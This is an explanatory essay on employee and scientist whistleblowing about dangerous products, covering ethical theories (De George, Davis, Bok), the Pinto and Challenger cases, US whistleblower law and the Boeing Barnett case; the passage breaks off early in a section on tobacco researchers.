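# Whistleblowing by scientists and employees about dangerous products, from tobacco to AI

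## What counts as whistleblowing, and when it is justified

Whistleblowing is the disclosure of wrongdoing or danger in an organisation by someone who works or used to work there. Since the 1970s, scientists, engineers and managers have blown the whistle on makers of drugs, cigarettes, chemicals and cars, and more recently on social media companies and developers of artificial intelligence. Some had discovered the hazard themselves as part of their job.

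Their disclosures matter because the company that sells a product is usually the first to test it, and it owns the results, including crash tests, animal studies and user surveys. A regulator can demand some of these, but only if it knows roughly what to ask for, and buyers can't demand them at all. Outsiders eventually gather their own evidence, because people get hurt and doctors or statisticians notice, but for a slow poison that can take decades. Until then, regulators and buyers depend on what the company chooses to tell them, and an employee who has seen the results is one of the few people who can tell them more.

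### The definition and its edges

*Organizational Dissidence* (Near and Miceli, 1985) defines whistleblowing as the disclosure of "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" by current or former members of the organisation responsible, to people or bodies that may be able to do something about them. Most researchers use this definition. Under it, a whistleblower can be a former employee, someone who reports anonymously, or an auditor whose job is to report misconduct. A chief executive who discloses a practice she could simply stop is not a whistleblower, because Near and Miceli have in mind people who lack that authority. The disclosure must also go to someone who may be able to act, such as a regulator, a journalist or the board, so telling a friend doesn't count.

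For dangerous products the important word is "illegitimate", since many of them were legal to sell at the time. Near and Miceli borrow the idea from the sociologist Max Weber: a practice is legitimate when the organisation's members and society accept its authority to engage in it. Managers and employees may well disagree about whether a practice is legitimate, and the employee's judgement starts the process. So an employee who discloses a serious danger to the public is a whistleblower even if the company has broken no law. She is also a whistleblower if she turns out to be wrong, provided she reasonably believed her information was evidence of wrongdoing, according to *Working with Whistleblowers as an Advocacy Organization*, a guide from the Government Accountability Project, an American non-profit that represents whistleblowers.

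Leaking and whistleblowing overlap. A leaker releases confidential information unofficially, for any reason; a government aide, for example, may leak a plan to see how voters react. A whistleblower may leak, but may also use a hotline or testify under oath. Delmas (2015), in *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, classes the unauthorised taking and release of classified information as "political vigilantism", and thinks it justifiable when the person acts within limits and exposes something the public ought to know and debate. A company has a weaker case for keeping its product test results secret than a government has for classified information, though contracts and trade-secret law do cover those results.

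Stealing secrets differs from whistleblowing in its aim. Near and Miceli exclude from whistleblowing acts that employees intend to damage the organisation, such as theft and embezzlement. An engineer who sells a design to a competitor is a thief, but one who copies test results and gives them to a regulator can still be a whistleblower, even if doing so breaks a contract or possibly a law.

The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished "exit" from "voice". Resignation is exit, and whistleblowing is a form of voice. A public resignation that says only that the employee has lost confidence in the management is still just exit. If the resignation letter also tells readers about a danger they had not heard of, it is a disclosure as well.

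Expert dissent is the hardest related activity to distinguish from whistleblowing. Scientists and engineers often disagree about risk, and arguing for a thicker part or a longer trial is ordinary work. Near and Miceli leave out employees who merely suggest improvements to things they dislike. De Maria (2008), in *Whistleblowers and Organizational Protesters*, similarly treats protest as a separate activity, which employees may carry out inside the organisation or in public. But a disagreement about a safety margin can also be about whether people will die, and then it is hard to say when the dissenter becomes a whistleblower.

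### Inside, outside and what it costs

An internal report is a concern raised with managers, the board or a company hotline. An external disclosure takes the concern to a regulator, legislators, the press or another private body. Some scholars reserve the word whistleblowing for external disclosures. Near and Miceli count both, so long as the complaint goes to someone besides the employee's immediate supervisor, because both challenge managers' authority. An internal report that fails often becomes an external disclosure. De Maria describes a nurse in a Canadian hospital who reported internally that a colleague was dealing inappropriately with psychologically disturbed patients. She got nowhere, went to the professional regulator in Ontario, and angered her colleagues.

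Near and Miceli divide whistleblowing into four decisions. The observer decides whether the practice is wrong, and then whether to report it. The organisation decides whether to stop the practice, and then whether to punish the whistleblower. These last two decisions are separate, so a company can stop the practice and still fire the employee who reported it.

Retaliation is punishment for raising a concern, and it includes dismissal, demotion, harassment and lawsuits. Lawsuits, or the threat of them, can be the most expensive for the whistleblower. Tyler Shultz, an employee of the blood-testing company Theranos, told a state regulator in 2015 that the firm was deceiving people about how well its tests worked. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics*, the company's lawyers then hounded him and his family, costing them hundreds of thousands of dollars.

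Employment in the United States is at-will by default, which means an employer may dismiss a worker for any reason the law does not forbid. An employer can therefore fire someone for objecting to a dangerous product unless a court or legislature has made an exception. Many have now made exceptions, but the protection is uneven.

Contracts can also restrict what employees say. A non-disclosure agreement forbids a person to reveal confidential information, and employees commonly sign one when they join a company. A non-disparagement agreement forbids a person to criticise the company, even on the basis of public facts, and companies tend to ask for it when someone leaves. An engineer bound only by a non-disclosure agreement can still tell a newspaper that she considers her former employer reckless, as long as she reveals no secrets, but a non-disparagement agreement would forbid this. US law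 voids some of these promises where they would keep a person from going to a regulator, but it gives much less protection to someone who wants to talk to a journalist.

### De George's conditions and the Ford Pinto

Those costs, and the damage a mistaken accusation can do, bear on when an employee may go outside the company and when she must. The best-known account of these conditions came from a case about a car.

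Ford began selling the Pinto, a cheap small car, in 1970. Its fuel tank sat behind the rear axle, where a collision from behind could crush it. Ford's crash tests before the launch had shown prototypes leaking fuel after rear impacts at about 20 miles per hour, and the fixes were inexpensive. No federal standard at the time required the tank to survive a rear impact, and Ford sold the car without the fixes. On August 10, 1978, a vehicle hit a Pinto from behind on an Indiana highway. The tank ruptured, and the fire killed three teenagers. Indiana prosecuted Ford for reckless homicide, and a jury acquitted the company in 1980.

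The philosopher Richard De George asked what Ford's engineers should have done. He offered "a rule of thumb" for engineers and other workers in large corporations, which Lee (2006), in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, reproduces. An employee may go public about a product's safety if:

1. the product will do serious and considerable harm;
2. she has told her superiors about her concern;
3. having got no satisfaction from them, she has tried every channel within the company, up to the board of directors.

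She has a duty to go public only if two more things are true:

4. she holds documents that would persuade a reasonable and impartial outsider that she is right and the company wrong;
5. she has strong evidence that publicity will in fact prevent the harm.

Whistleblowing can be permissible without being a duty because whistleblowers risk their jobs and sometimes much more. Most people doubt that morality demands such a sacrifice when it will achieve nothing. Boot (2022), in *Whistleblowing, ethics of*, raises the possibility that these risks mean whistleblowing always goes beyond the call of duty. De George, by contrast, thinks an employee has a duty to the public to give a warning that is well documented and will probably work.

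In the Pinto case, the fifth condition looks easier to meet in hindsight than it may have looked to employees inside Ford. In 1977 the magazine *Mother Jones* published an exposé that drew on internal Ford documents. Federal safety officials opened an investigation, and in 1978 Ford recalled about 1.5 million cars. Publicity helped bring about the recall, and it might have done so years earlier.

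De George's third and fourth conditions cause more trouble. Exhausting the internal channels takes time, during which people keep using the product and managers learn who is unhappy. To have documents that would convince an outsider, an employee usually has to copy papers that her contract forbids her to share.

*Ethics and the organizational person*, a later defence of De George's general approach, argues that engineers have no special duty to protect the public beyond that of any other employee in the same position. The duty depends on being in a position to know about a danger, so it also applies to toxicologists, data analysts and quality inspectors.

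### Davis's objection, and Roger Boisjoly

Michael Davis, a philosopher at the Illinois Institute of Technology, thinks that conditions like De George's fit real whistleblowers badly, for three reasons. Whistleblowers suffer heavily for speaking out, although the duty to prevent harm is supposed to bind people only when they can fulfill it without much sacrifice. They often reveal a wrong when there is no longer any injury to prevent. And they mostly fail, so if a duty to speak depends on a good chance of preventing harm, many people generally regarded as model whistleblowers had no such duty. Davis tested the point on the case of Roger Boisjoly.

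Boisjoly was an engineer at Morton Thiokol, the contractor that built the space shuttle's solid rocket boosters. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between each booster's segments against burning gas. In January 1985 he inspected the boosters from the coldest launch yet and found that hot gas had blown past the primary seals in two joints. In March, Thiokol's engineers ran a bench test that suggested why. They squeezed a ring between two plates, then drew the plates apart to imitate a joint opening under pressure. At 100°F the rubber stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F for more than ten minutes. In flight, the problem arose within 0.6 seconds during ignition.

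Boisjoly recalls in *Pre-Disaster Background* that Thiokol's engineering managers considered these results too sensitive to release to anyone. NASA, the customer whose astronauts depended on the joints, first saw the results in July. On July 31 Boisjoly wrote to the vice president of engineering that a failure in one of the booster's main joints could bring "a catastrophe of the highest order", in a memo that his boss stamped "company private".

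On January 27, 1986, the forecast for the next morning's launch of the space shuttle Challenger put the temperature of its booster seals below 30°F. Thiokol's engineers told NASA by teleconference not to launch with the seals below 53°F, the lowest seal temperature on any earlier flight. A NASA official replied that he was appalled by the recommendation, but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's managers asked for a five-minute break from the call, which lasted about thirty minutes. Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly later testified to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that he and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch, using sketches and photographs, until it was clear that nobody was listening. The senior manager present then told the vice president of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his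 management hat. The managers reversed the recommendation. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard, and the commission traced the loss to failed seals in a joint of the right-hand booster.

Up to this point Boisjoly had dissented forcefully and in writing, but within the normal chain of command. He did not think it was his place to go further. "I had my say," he told the commission, adding that he would never take away management's right to hear an engineer and then decide. The NASA officials who made the final decision did not know that the engineers still opposed the launch. The commission thought it highly unlikely that those officials would have launched had they known all the facts, so a telephone call to them, bypassing the chain of command, might have saved seven lives.

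De George's rule is hard to apply to that night. There was no time to go to the board, so on a strict reading Boisjoly did not even have permission to make the call. When NASA asked him to quantify his concern, he had to answer that he couldn't, so he also lacked the proof that the fourth condition requires. However, De George called his conditions a rule of thumb, and they can be read as sufficient but not necessary to justify going public.

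Davis was more interested in what Boisjoly did afterwards. In February 1986 Boisjoly handed a commission member a packet of his memos and reports, and in public testimony he contradicted his own general manager. The crew were already dead, and Davis argues that the point of speaking out was to stop being part of the wrong, not to prevent harm. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his complicity theory, an employee must blow the whistle when she believes that her firm is engaged in serious wrongdoing and that her own work will contribute to it unless she reveals what she knows. Davis adds that these beliefs must be justified and true. The duty does not depend on whether she succeeds, or on weighing the drawbacks of speaking out against the lives saved.

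Boisjoly's recollections fit this surprisingly well. In *Post-Disaster Treatment*, he writes that he had spent hours explaining the joints to managers at Thiokol and NASA, then realised they were using his explanations to appear knowledgeable while telling the commission half the story. If he had kept quiet, his expertise would have contributed to a misleading record. But he also gives a reason of De George's sort. He thought it unconscionable to withhold the truth because the shuttle programme needed it to make the right repairs. More crews were going to fly on those joints, so there was still harm to prevent, and defenders of De George have therefore replied that Davis misreads the case.

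Another problem with the complicity theory is that it covers only current employees, since a former employee's work no longer contributes to what the firm does. It would exclude Jeffrey Wigand, the tobacco scientist who spoke out after his employer had dismissed him, and many others who waited until they had left. For dangerous products, excluding these people seems wrong, and harm to the public remains the better guide to which disclosures the law should protect. Complicity does explain why a chemist who ran a test may feel obliged to speak about the result when a colleague who also knows it does not.

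### Loyalty

In May 1986 a Thiokol executive rebuked Boisjoly for making the company's embarrassing problems public. By then, Boisjoly writes, the company had cut him off from NASA and from the real work of redesigning the joint. He went on sick leave in July and never returned, living on disability pay of 60 per cent of his salary. Thiokol denied punishing him or Allan McDonald, another engineer who had testified, and said their jobs had changed as part of a reorganisation. In an editorial that year, *Punishing the Whistle-Blowers*, the Los Angeles Times found the denial hard to believe and reported that the commission's chairman, William Rogers, did not accept it either.

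The remark about dirty laundry is a charge of disloyalty, which the philosopher Sissela Bok took more seriously than most defenders of whistleblowers do. Her *Whistleblowing and Professional Responsibilities* (1980) says that whistleblowers "sound an alarm from within the very organization in which they work". Because the alarm comes from a colleague, it is both more forceful and more hurtful. Bok finds three elements in the act, dissent, accusation and a breach of loyalty, and each brings its own obligation. A dissenter should make sure of the facts, an accuser should be fair to the people she names, and someone about to be disloyal to colleagues should first try the routes that don't require it. Bok thinks the breach is often justified, but that it remains a breach even then.

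Others deny that whistleblowing is disloyal. Ronald Duska argues that employment is an exchange of money for labour, and that nobody can owe loyalty to a company. Robert Larmer argues that trying to stop an employer's wrongdoing can itself be loyal. Duska seems right about companies, but his argument is less convincing when it comes to loyalty to the people in them. Boisjoly's colleagues believed that his testimony was hurting the firm they all depended on, and morale suffered so badly that he asked to meet the chief executive. In *Professional Responsibility and Conduct*, Boisjoly quotes with approval the engineer Adolph Ackerman, who held that engineers must tell what they know through the normal channels first and, when those fail, "through whatever avenues we can find".

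### Four questions for every case

The disputes over harm, complicity and loyalty all turn on particulars, so it helps to put the same questions to each case.

- What did the company know, and what did it hide? If the public already had the same information, the employee was offering an opinion, which may be valuable but is not a disclosure.
- Whom did the insider tell? A manager, a regulator and a reporter can do different things with the same document, and the law treats an employee differently depending on which of them she chose.
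- What protected the insider? A statute may exist and fail to work, and someone without legal protection may still have savings, a good lawyer or an angry senator on her side.
- What changed that would not have changed anyway? Recalls, settlements and new laws often follow a disclosure that did little to cause them, because a lawsuit or an outside study was already on its way.

The last question is the hardest to answer, even for Challenger. Video of the explosion appeared to show a plume of flame from a booster, and investigators would probably have found the failed joint without Boisjoly's help. They would have found it harder to learn about the July memo or what Thiokol's managers did while the line was muted. The role of the cold was also in some doubt. When commission members asked Boisjoly and McDonald to review NASA's accident analysis, Boisjoly returned twelve pages of comments arguing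 that the analysis played down the temperature, and by his account the members agreed.

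## Pierce v. Ortho and the US laws that followed

Until the 1970s, an American company could usually fire someone for objecting to a dangerous product without legal consequences, because the at-will rule had few exceptions. Judges then created a general exception, and legislatures added others for particular industries. One of the leading cases, Pierce v. Ortho, concerned a doctor who objected to the sweetener in a medicine for infants.

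### Pierce and Geary

Grace Pierce, a physician, joined Ortho Pharmaceutical in New Jersey in 1971 and by 1973 was directing its research on therapeutic drugs. She had signed no contract except a secrecy agreement. In the spring of 1975 she was the only physician on a team developing a liquid form of loperamide, a diarrhoea treatment, for infants, children and elderly people. The formula contained saccharin, and scientists disagreed at the time about whether saccharin caused cancer. The European version contained a similar amount, but the whole team agreed that the formula was unsuitable for the United States. A version with less saccharin might have taken about three months to develop.

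By March 28 everyone on the team except Pierce had decided to go ahead anyway, apparently because Ortho's marketing division wanted them to. The next step was to ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to test the drug on people. Pierce wrote to the team that they could not justify asking, given the controversy over saccharin. On May 9 she told her supervisor, Samuel Pasquale, that continuing the work would violate the Hippocratic oath as she understood it. He took her off the project. By her account, he criticised her competence at a meeting in June, where she also learned that Ortho would not promote her. She then resigned and sued.

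The trial judge ruled for Ortho because an at-will employer needs no reason to dismiss an employee. In 1980 the New Jersey Supreme Court rejected that reasoning but still ruled for Ortho. In *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp*, Justice Pollock (1980) held for the majority that an employee can sue when her dismissal is "contrary to a clear mandate of public policy". Lawyers call this the public-policy exception to at-will employment. The mandate can come from statutes, regulations, court decisions and sometimes a profession's code of ethics, but not from an employee's private conscience. If she doesn't identify a specific expression of public policy, the judge may dismiss her case before trial.

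Pierce failed this test, even though the court assumed in her favour that Ortho had forced her out solely because of loperamide. She had testified that saccharin was controversial, not that it was unsafe, and her lawyer conceded that she did not intend to ask a jury to decide whether it was safe. The Hippocratic oath tells doctors to do no harm, but Pollock found nothing in it against research without human subjects. Ortho could not test the drug on anyone until the FDA had reviewed the application, so Pierce could not have hurt a patient by continuing to work. Pollock wrote that "chaos would result" if one doctor could decide, as a matter of conscience, whether a research project went on.

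Justice Morris Pashman dissented. He cited four codes of medical ethics that restrict risky experiments on people, including the Declaration of Helsinki and the Nuremberg Code, and thought any of them could supply the mandate. Because the court had announced its rule only that day, he thought Pierce deserved a chance to show at trial that her case met it. The majority replied that she had not relied on any of those codes.

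The majority's trust in the FDA was reasonable on these facts. An application has to give the drug's full formula, so the agency would have seen the saccharin and could have refused the application. The argument would be much weaker if Ortho had been hiding a bad test result. Pierce was probably wrong about the danger of saccharin, though nobody could have known that in 1975. The FDA proposed banning it in 1977 because it caused bladder tumours in rats, but scientists later concluded that the mechanism behind those tumours does not operate in people, and in 2000 the government took saccharin off its list of suspected carcinogens.

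Six years before Pierce lost, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court ruled 4–3 against George Geary, who sold steel pipe to the oil and gas industry for US Steel. Geary believed that the company had not properly tested a new casing for use under high pressure, and that the casing endangered anyone who used it. When his superiors told him to follow directions, he agreed, but he kept objecting and took the matter to a vice-president. By his account, the company then re-evaluated the casing and withdrew it from sale. US Steel fired him in July 1967. The company denied withdrawing the product because of him, but at that stage of the case the court had to accept his version as true.

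In *Geary v. United States Steel Corp*, Justice Pomeroy (1974) wrote that the most natural inference was that Geary "had made a nuisance of himself" by going over his superiors' heads. Pomeroy even counted the withdrawal of the casing against Geary, reasoning that since the company had accepted his point, it had no evident reason to punish him for making it. Justice Samuel Roberts, dissenting, pointed out that US Steel could also have fired Geary for keeping quiet, because an employee has a legal duty to tell his employer about matters like this.

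Geary had taken his concern up through the company, as Richard De George's conditions require before an employee goes public, and the court treated this as the reason he could be fired. Pomeroy stressed that Geary was a salesman with no expertise in product safety, and acknowledged that the risk of abuse is greater when an employee's job requires expert judgement about safety. Pierce had that kind of job, and she lost because other experts disagreed with her. Together, the two rulings left little protection for anyone who warns of a danger that is still in dispute, as most dangers are when a product is new.

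The exception does help when a written rule already forbids what the employer wants. In *Kalman v. Grand Union*, a 1982 New Jersey case, a supermarket fired a pharmacist who objected to closing the pharmacy on a holiday while the rest of the store stayed open. The trial judge dismissed his claim under Pierce, but an appeals court revived it because state pharmacy rules and the profession's code supported him. New Jersey's legislature went further in 1986 with the Conscientious Employee Protection Act, which also protects workers who object to practices they reasonably believe are incompatible with a clear public policy on health or safety.

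Most states now recognise some version of the public-policy exception, but they differ over what counts as public policy. Some courts refused to create an exception, including New York's highest court, which left the matter to the legislature in 1983.

### Protection by industry

Congress has passed laws industry by industry to protect private employees who report dangerous products, but it has never passed a general one. Luskin traces this pattern in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, from nuclear energy in 1978 to airlines in 2000 and Wall Street in 2010, and places a bill for AI workers in the same pattern. The laws often followed scandals. The consumer-products law came after a wave of toy recalls over lead paint in 2007, and the food law came after a salmonella outbreak that killed nine people and was traced to a peanut processor.

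These are the main federal laws for employees who report dangerous products:

| Law | Employers it covers | Time to file | Can the worker move the case to federal court? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic Substances Control Act (1976) | Any employer, for matters under the act | 30 days | No |
| AIR21 (2000) | Airlines, aircraft makers, and their contractors and suppliers | 90 days | No |
| Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act (2008) | Manufacturers, private labellers, distributors and retailers | 180 days | Yes, after 210 days without a final decision |
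| Food Safety Modernization Act (2011) | Companies that make, pack, transport, store or import food | 180 days | Yes, after 210 days without a final decision |
| MAP-21 (2012) | Vehicle makers, parts suppliers and dealerships | 180 days | Yes, after 210 days without a final decision |

The consumer-products law leaves out drugs and tobacco, which other statutes regulate. A drug researcher in Pierce's position therefore still has no comparable federal protection, although fraud and securities laws sometimes help. For years it was unclear whether AIR21 covered aircraft makers, because it originally named only air carriers and their contractors. The Department of Labor (2021) describes a complaint from a man who had reported safety problems on an aircraft being flight-tested in Wichita. The government dismissed the complaint because the company was not an air carrier. In 2020, after two crashes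 of Boeing's 737 MAX, Congress amended the law to name aircraft manufacturers.

Each law makes retaliation illegal only for a protected disclosure, meaning one whose content, recipient and maker all meet the statute's conditions. Under AIR21, the person making the disclosure must work for a covered company, the information must relate to a violation or alleged violation of an aviation safety rule or another federal law, and the recipient must be the employer or the federal government. An engineer who gives the same information to a newspaper has no claim under AIR21 if the company fires her for it.

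The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Department of Labor, receives complaints under all five laws. OSHA's *Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century* reproduces the text of AIR21, which sets out a fairly typical procedure:

1. The worker files within 90 days of the retaliation.
2. OSHA hears from both sides and has 60 days to investigate and issue findings.
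3. If it finds for the worker, it can order the company to take her back at once, even if the company objects.
4. Either side has 30 days to ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, a judge who works within the department.
5. The losing side can appeal inside the department and then to a federal appeals court.

Under AIR21, a worker who wins gets her job back with back pay, compensation for other harm, and her legal costs, but no punitive damages. A worker whose complaint was frivolous or in bad faith may owe the employer up to $1,000 toward its legal fees.

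OSHA often takes far longer than the 60-day limit. Karlene Petitt, a Delta Air Lines pilot, filed under AIR21 in June 2016 after giving managers a report on safety problems. OSHA took until July 2018 to dismiss her complaint for lack of evidence (Department of Labor, 2020). She asked for a hearing, and in December 2020 the judge ruled for her and ordered Delta to pay her $500,000. A worker can therefore get OSHA's decision overturned, but may need several years and a good lawyer to do it.

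Workers in some industries can avoid the delay by going to federal court, where they can ask for a jury, but AIR21 doesn't give aviation workers this option. The Department of Labor's *Administrative Review Board Decisions* (2026) includes a trucking case under a law with a similar option. The worker filed his complaint in November 2024, and OSHA rejected it ten months later. He objected, then took the case to a federal court, and the department closed its own file in July 2026.

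### The contributing-factor test

Companies rarely admit that they fired someone for raising a concern. They say the employee's work was poor or they were cutting staff, and sometimes this is partly true. The outcome of many cases therefore depends on the rules of proof. AIR21 uses the contributing-factor test, and Congress has since used it in many other whistleblower laws, including those for consumer products, food and vehicles.

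To get an investigation, the worker must first point to facts suggesting that she made a protected disclosure, that the employer knew or suspected it, that the employer then acted against her, and that the disclosure contributed to this. At this stage, close timing between the disclosure and the punishment can be enough to suggest that one contributed to the other. To win, she must prove all four points by the ordinary civil standard, which is that they are more likely true than not. She doesn't have to show that the disclosure was the main reason.

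The burden then moves to the employer, which can still avoid liability by proving that it would have done the same thing if she had never spoken. This takes "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than she had to meet, so a judge who finds the employer's account only slightly more likely than hers must rule for her.

Suppose a food company fires an inspector who was often late and had reported contaminated flour. If the report played some part in the firing, she has met her burden, even though she was often late. The company must then show convincingly that it would have fired her for lateness alone, for example with records of colleagues it fired for lateness. Under an ordinary test of causation, she would have to prove that she would still have her job if she had not made the report. That is much harder because the company holds most of the evidence about its reasons.

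Courts disagree about how large a part whistleblowing must play in a dismissal to count as a contributing factor. Trevor Murray, an analyst fired by the bank UBS, sued under a securities law that uses AIR21's test, and a jury awarded him $903,300. The Supreme Court held unanimously in 2024 that he did not have to prove that UBS meant to retaliate. But in February 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the verdict because the trial judge had told jurors that whistleblowing was a contributing factor if it "tended to affect in any way" the decision to fire him. According to Insurance Journal's *UBS Whistleblower Verdict Thrown Out Despite Supreme Court Win* (2025), Judge Michael Park wrote that the whistleblowing must actually help cause the dismissal, and that merely influencing it is not enough.

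In his *Murray v. UBS Securities Petition* (2025), Murray counted eight other federal appeals courts that use the broader wording. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in November 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025). Workers in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, the states Park's court covers, therefore face a somewhat stricter test than workers in much of the country.

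### Violations and dangers

The test for causation matters only if the law protects the report, and for dangerous products the hardest condition to meet is often the one on what the report must be about. A violation standard protects only reports that someone has broken a law, while a danger standard also protects reports of a serious danger to the public, even if no one has broken a law.

California Labor Code section 1102.5 protects employees in every industry who report legal violations to a government agency, a supervisor, or a colleague with power to investigate or fix the problem. It also protects workers who refuse to take part in a violation. The employee may be mistaken, so long as she has reasonable cause to believe that her information discloses a violation of a statute, rule or regulation. But she must have some law in mind, and a Ford engineer who complained in 1971 about the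 Pinto's fuel tank would have had trouble naming one that the design violated.

New York Labor Law section 740 now protects employees who report a danger even if it breaks no law. The state passed the original law in 1984, the year after its highest court refused to create a public-policy exception. That version protected a report only if the employer had violated a law and the violation endangered the public. In 1996 the court held that the violation had to be real, so an employee who was reasonably mistaken had no protection. Amendments that took effect in January 2022 cover any practice that the employee reasonably believes either breaks the law or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". They also cover former employees and independent contractors. Before going to a public body, an employee must normally make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor, though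 not if the danger is imminent and serious. George Geary would have had a strong claim under this law.

Federal employees have had similar wording since the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978, and the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 strengthened their protection. Their law also covers disclosures to more kinds of recipients, generally including the press unless the information is classified or a statute forbids its release. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled for Robert MacLean, an air marshal who had told a reporter that the government was cutting marshals from overnight flights during a hijacking alert. The agency's regulations barred the disclosure, but the court held that only a statute could take away his protection. A safety reviewer at the FDA therefore has broader protection than a researcher at the company whose drug she reviews.

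A danger standard also has limits. In 2010 the appeals court that hears most federal employees' cases listed what makes a danger substantial and specific: how likely the harm is, how soon it may come, and how bad it would be. A worker who warns of a collapsing bridge easily meets this standard, but a chemist who suspects that a compound will cause cancer in thirty years may not. Pierce said only that saccharin was controversial, so she would probably have struggled even under New York's present law.

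The gap between the two standards is smaller in heavily regulated industries. A company that learns its consumer product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission, so hiding a serious danger is itself a violation. An employee who reports the concealment meets even a violation standard. A new industry with few rules may have no such duty, so its employees need a danger standard most. In 2025, California, home to several of the largest AI developers, partly closed this gap for their employees with a separate law, SB 53.

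### Trade secrets

Whistleblowers also need evidence, and the evidence usually belongs to the company. An engineer who copies test data to prove her case may be sued or even prosecuted for taking trade secrets. In 2016 Congress gave whistleblowers a partial defence, now in section 1833(b) of title 18 of the US Code.

The section gives a person immunity under federal and state trade-secret law if she discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. She may also include the secret in a court filing if she files it under seal, so that the public can't read it. If she sues her employer for retaliation, she can share the secret with her lawyer and use it in the case, as long as any filing that contains it is under seal. Employers must mention this immunity in confidentiality agreements. An employer that doesn't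 can still sue, but it can't recover extra damages or legal fees from an employee it failed to notify.

The immunity doesn't cover disclosures to a journalist, an outside scientist or a safety charity. It also requires a suspected violation of law, so an employee in New York could be protected from dismissal for reporting a lawful but dangerous product, yet have no immunity for disclosing the secret formula she attached to the report. The immunity applies to liability under trade-secret law, and the text includes nothing about claims for breach of contract. It also doesn't excuse breaking into a computer system to get the documents.

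The immunity may not end a lawsuit quickly, even if the employee gave the documents to a lawyer, and he may have to pay for a defence before he wins. In 2016 the insurer Unum sued an employee, Timothy Loftus, who had carried boxes of documents out of the office and given them to his lawyer. Loftus invoked the immunity, but a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the case because the record did not yet show what the documents contained or whether he had used them only to report a violation.

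### John Barnett and Boeing

John Barnett's complaint against Boeing shows how the aviation law can work from the start of a case to its end. Barnett had worked at Boeing for more than twenty years when, in 2010, it made him a quality manager on the 787 Dreamliner at its new factory in North Charleston, South Carolina. His lawyers, Robert Turkewitz and Brian Knowles, set out his allegations in *Barnett v. Boeing First Amended Complaint*, which became public in March 2024.

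Barnett alleged that managers pressed him not to document defects so that production could stay on schedule. In June 2014 he complained to Boeing's corporate ethics office about his manager. He said the office upheld the complaint but did nothing. A month later the manager cut his performance score to 15, where 18 was satisfactory. He was told in his review to talk to people face to face "instead of using e-mail to express process violations". That August he found that fasteners in the cabin floor were shedding slivers of titanium up to three inches long onto the wiring below. He wanted the slivers cleaned out, but by his account his manager said this would cost too much and took him off the problem.

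In 2016 he reported that 75 of 300 emergency oxygen bottles failed to fire in a test, and again lost responsibility for the investigation. He also alleged that managers blocked his transfers to other Boeing sites. He filed another ethics complaint in October, and Boeing told him on January 5, 2017 that it found no support for his claim about the transfers. On January 16 he filed an AIR21 complaint with OSHA. He went on medical leave a week later and retired on March 1.

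His disclosures fitted AIR21's violation standard well. Aviation rules require manufacturers to document work, defects and parts, so almost every safety problem he raised was also an alleged breach of a regulation. The 90-day deadline was a bigger problem, because the low score was more than two years old. His lawyers argued that the score was part of a single pattern of harassment that had continued until he left. The Supreme Court had accepted this kind of argument in a discrimination case in 2002.

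Boeing disputed most of this. *The Boeing whistleblower testified for 12 hours before his suicide* (Tully, 2024) reproduces a statement in which the company said that it had reviewed and addressed Barnett's concerns, that engineering analysis had found no effect on aircraft safety, and that it strictly prohibited retaliation. Boeing's lawyers produced an email in which a manager thanked Barnett for his work on the slivers, and a review urging him to work in grey areas "while maintaining compliance". The review reads less like an order to break the rules than Barnett's account does.

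The physical defects were real, whatever their importance. Tully reports that the Federal Aviation Administration found slivers in all ten aircraft it inspected. Boeing changed its production to keep slivers out of new planes, but maintained that they had posed no threat. It also confirmed that some of the oxygen equipment did not work, and fixed it. Barnett's reports may well have prompted these changes, but other people were also looking at the factory. The defects don't show whether Boeing punished him for reporting them.

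OSHA had 60 days to make a finding on that question but took until 2020, when it found for Boeing. Barnett asked for a hearing, and Boeing asked the administrative law judge to dismiss the case. The judge refused, ruling that the complaint "adequately alleges a pattern of retaliatory conduct", which allowed Barnett to try to prove his allegations. The consumer-products law would have let him move to federal court in August 2017, but under AIR21 he had to wait. Whistleblower Network News quotes whistleblowers' lawyers who blame such delays on understaffing at the Department of Labor.

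Barnett gave evidence to lawyers for both sides on March 7 and 8, 2024, seven years after he had filed. He died by suicide before the third day of testimony. His family continued the retaliation case and in March 2025 filed a second suit, alleging that Boeing's treatment of him had caused his death. Tully (2025), in *Superlawyer David Boies expected to hit Boeing with wrongful-death suit*, reported that mediation had failed and that the family's lawyers expected a trial.

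Boeing settled both cases later in 2025. Claims Journal's *Boeing Settles Whistleblower Suit Over Suicide of Quality Inspector* (2025) reports that the company agreed to pay at least $50,000 over his death, including $20,000 for legal fees and costs. The parties kept the other terms confidential. Boeing denied that its actions contributed to his death, and no judge decided whether it had retaliated against him.

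## Tobacco: the nicotine researchers and Jeffrey Wigand

By the 1980s it was well known that cigarettes kill, because the US Surgeon General had reported in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer. Whether smoking was addictive was less settled. The 1964 report had called it a habit rather than an addiction, and tobacco companies used this in court, arguing that smokers knew the risks and could stop if they wanted to. A company scientist with evidence that nicotine kept people smoking therefore threatened the industry's main defence against lawsuits.

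### Victor DeNoble's rats

In 1980 Philip Morris hired Victor DeNoble, an experimental psychologist, to set up a laboratory in Richmond, Virginia. To make a safer cigarette, the company wanted a nicotine substitute that would be as rewarding to the brain but wouldn't strain the heart. DeNoble described the work under oath two decades later in *Written Direct Testimony of Victor J. DeNoble, II, Ph.D*, for the federal government's fraud case against the industry. He testified that staff brought laboratory animals in at night or in the early morning, and that for about two years his managers forbade him to discuss the research with colleagues outside the project.

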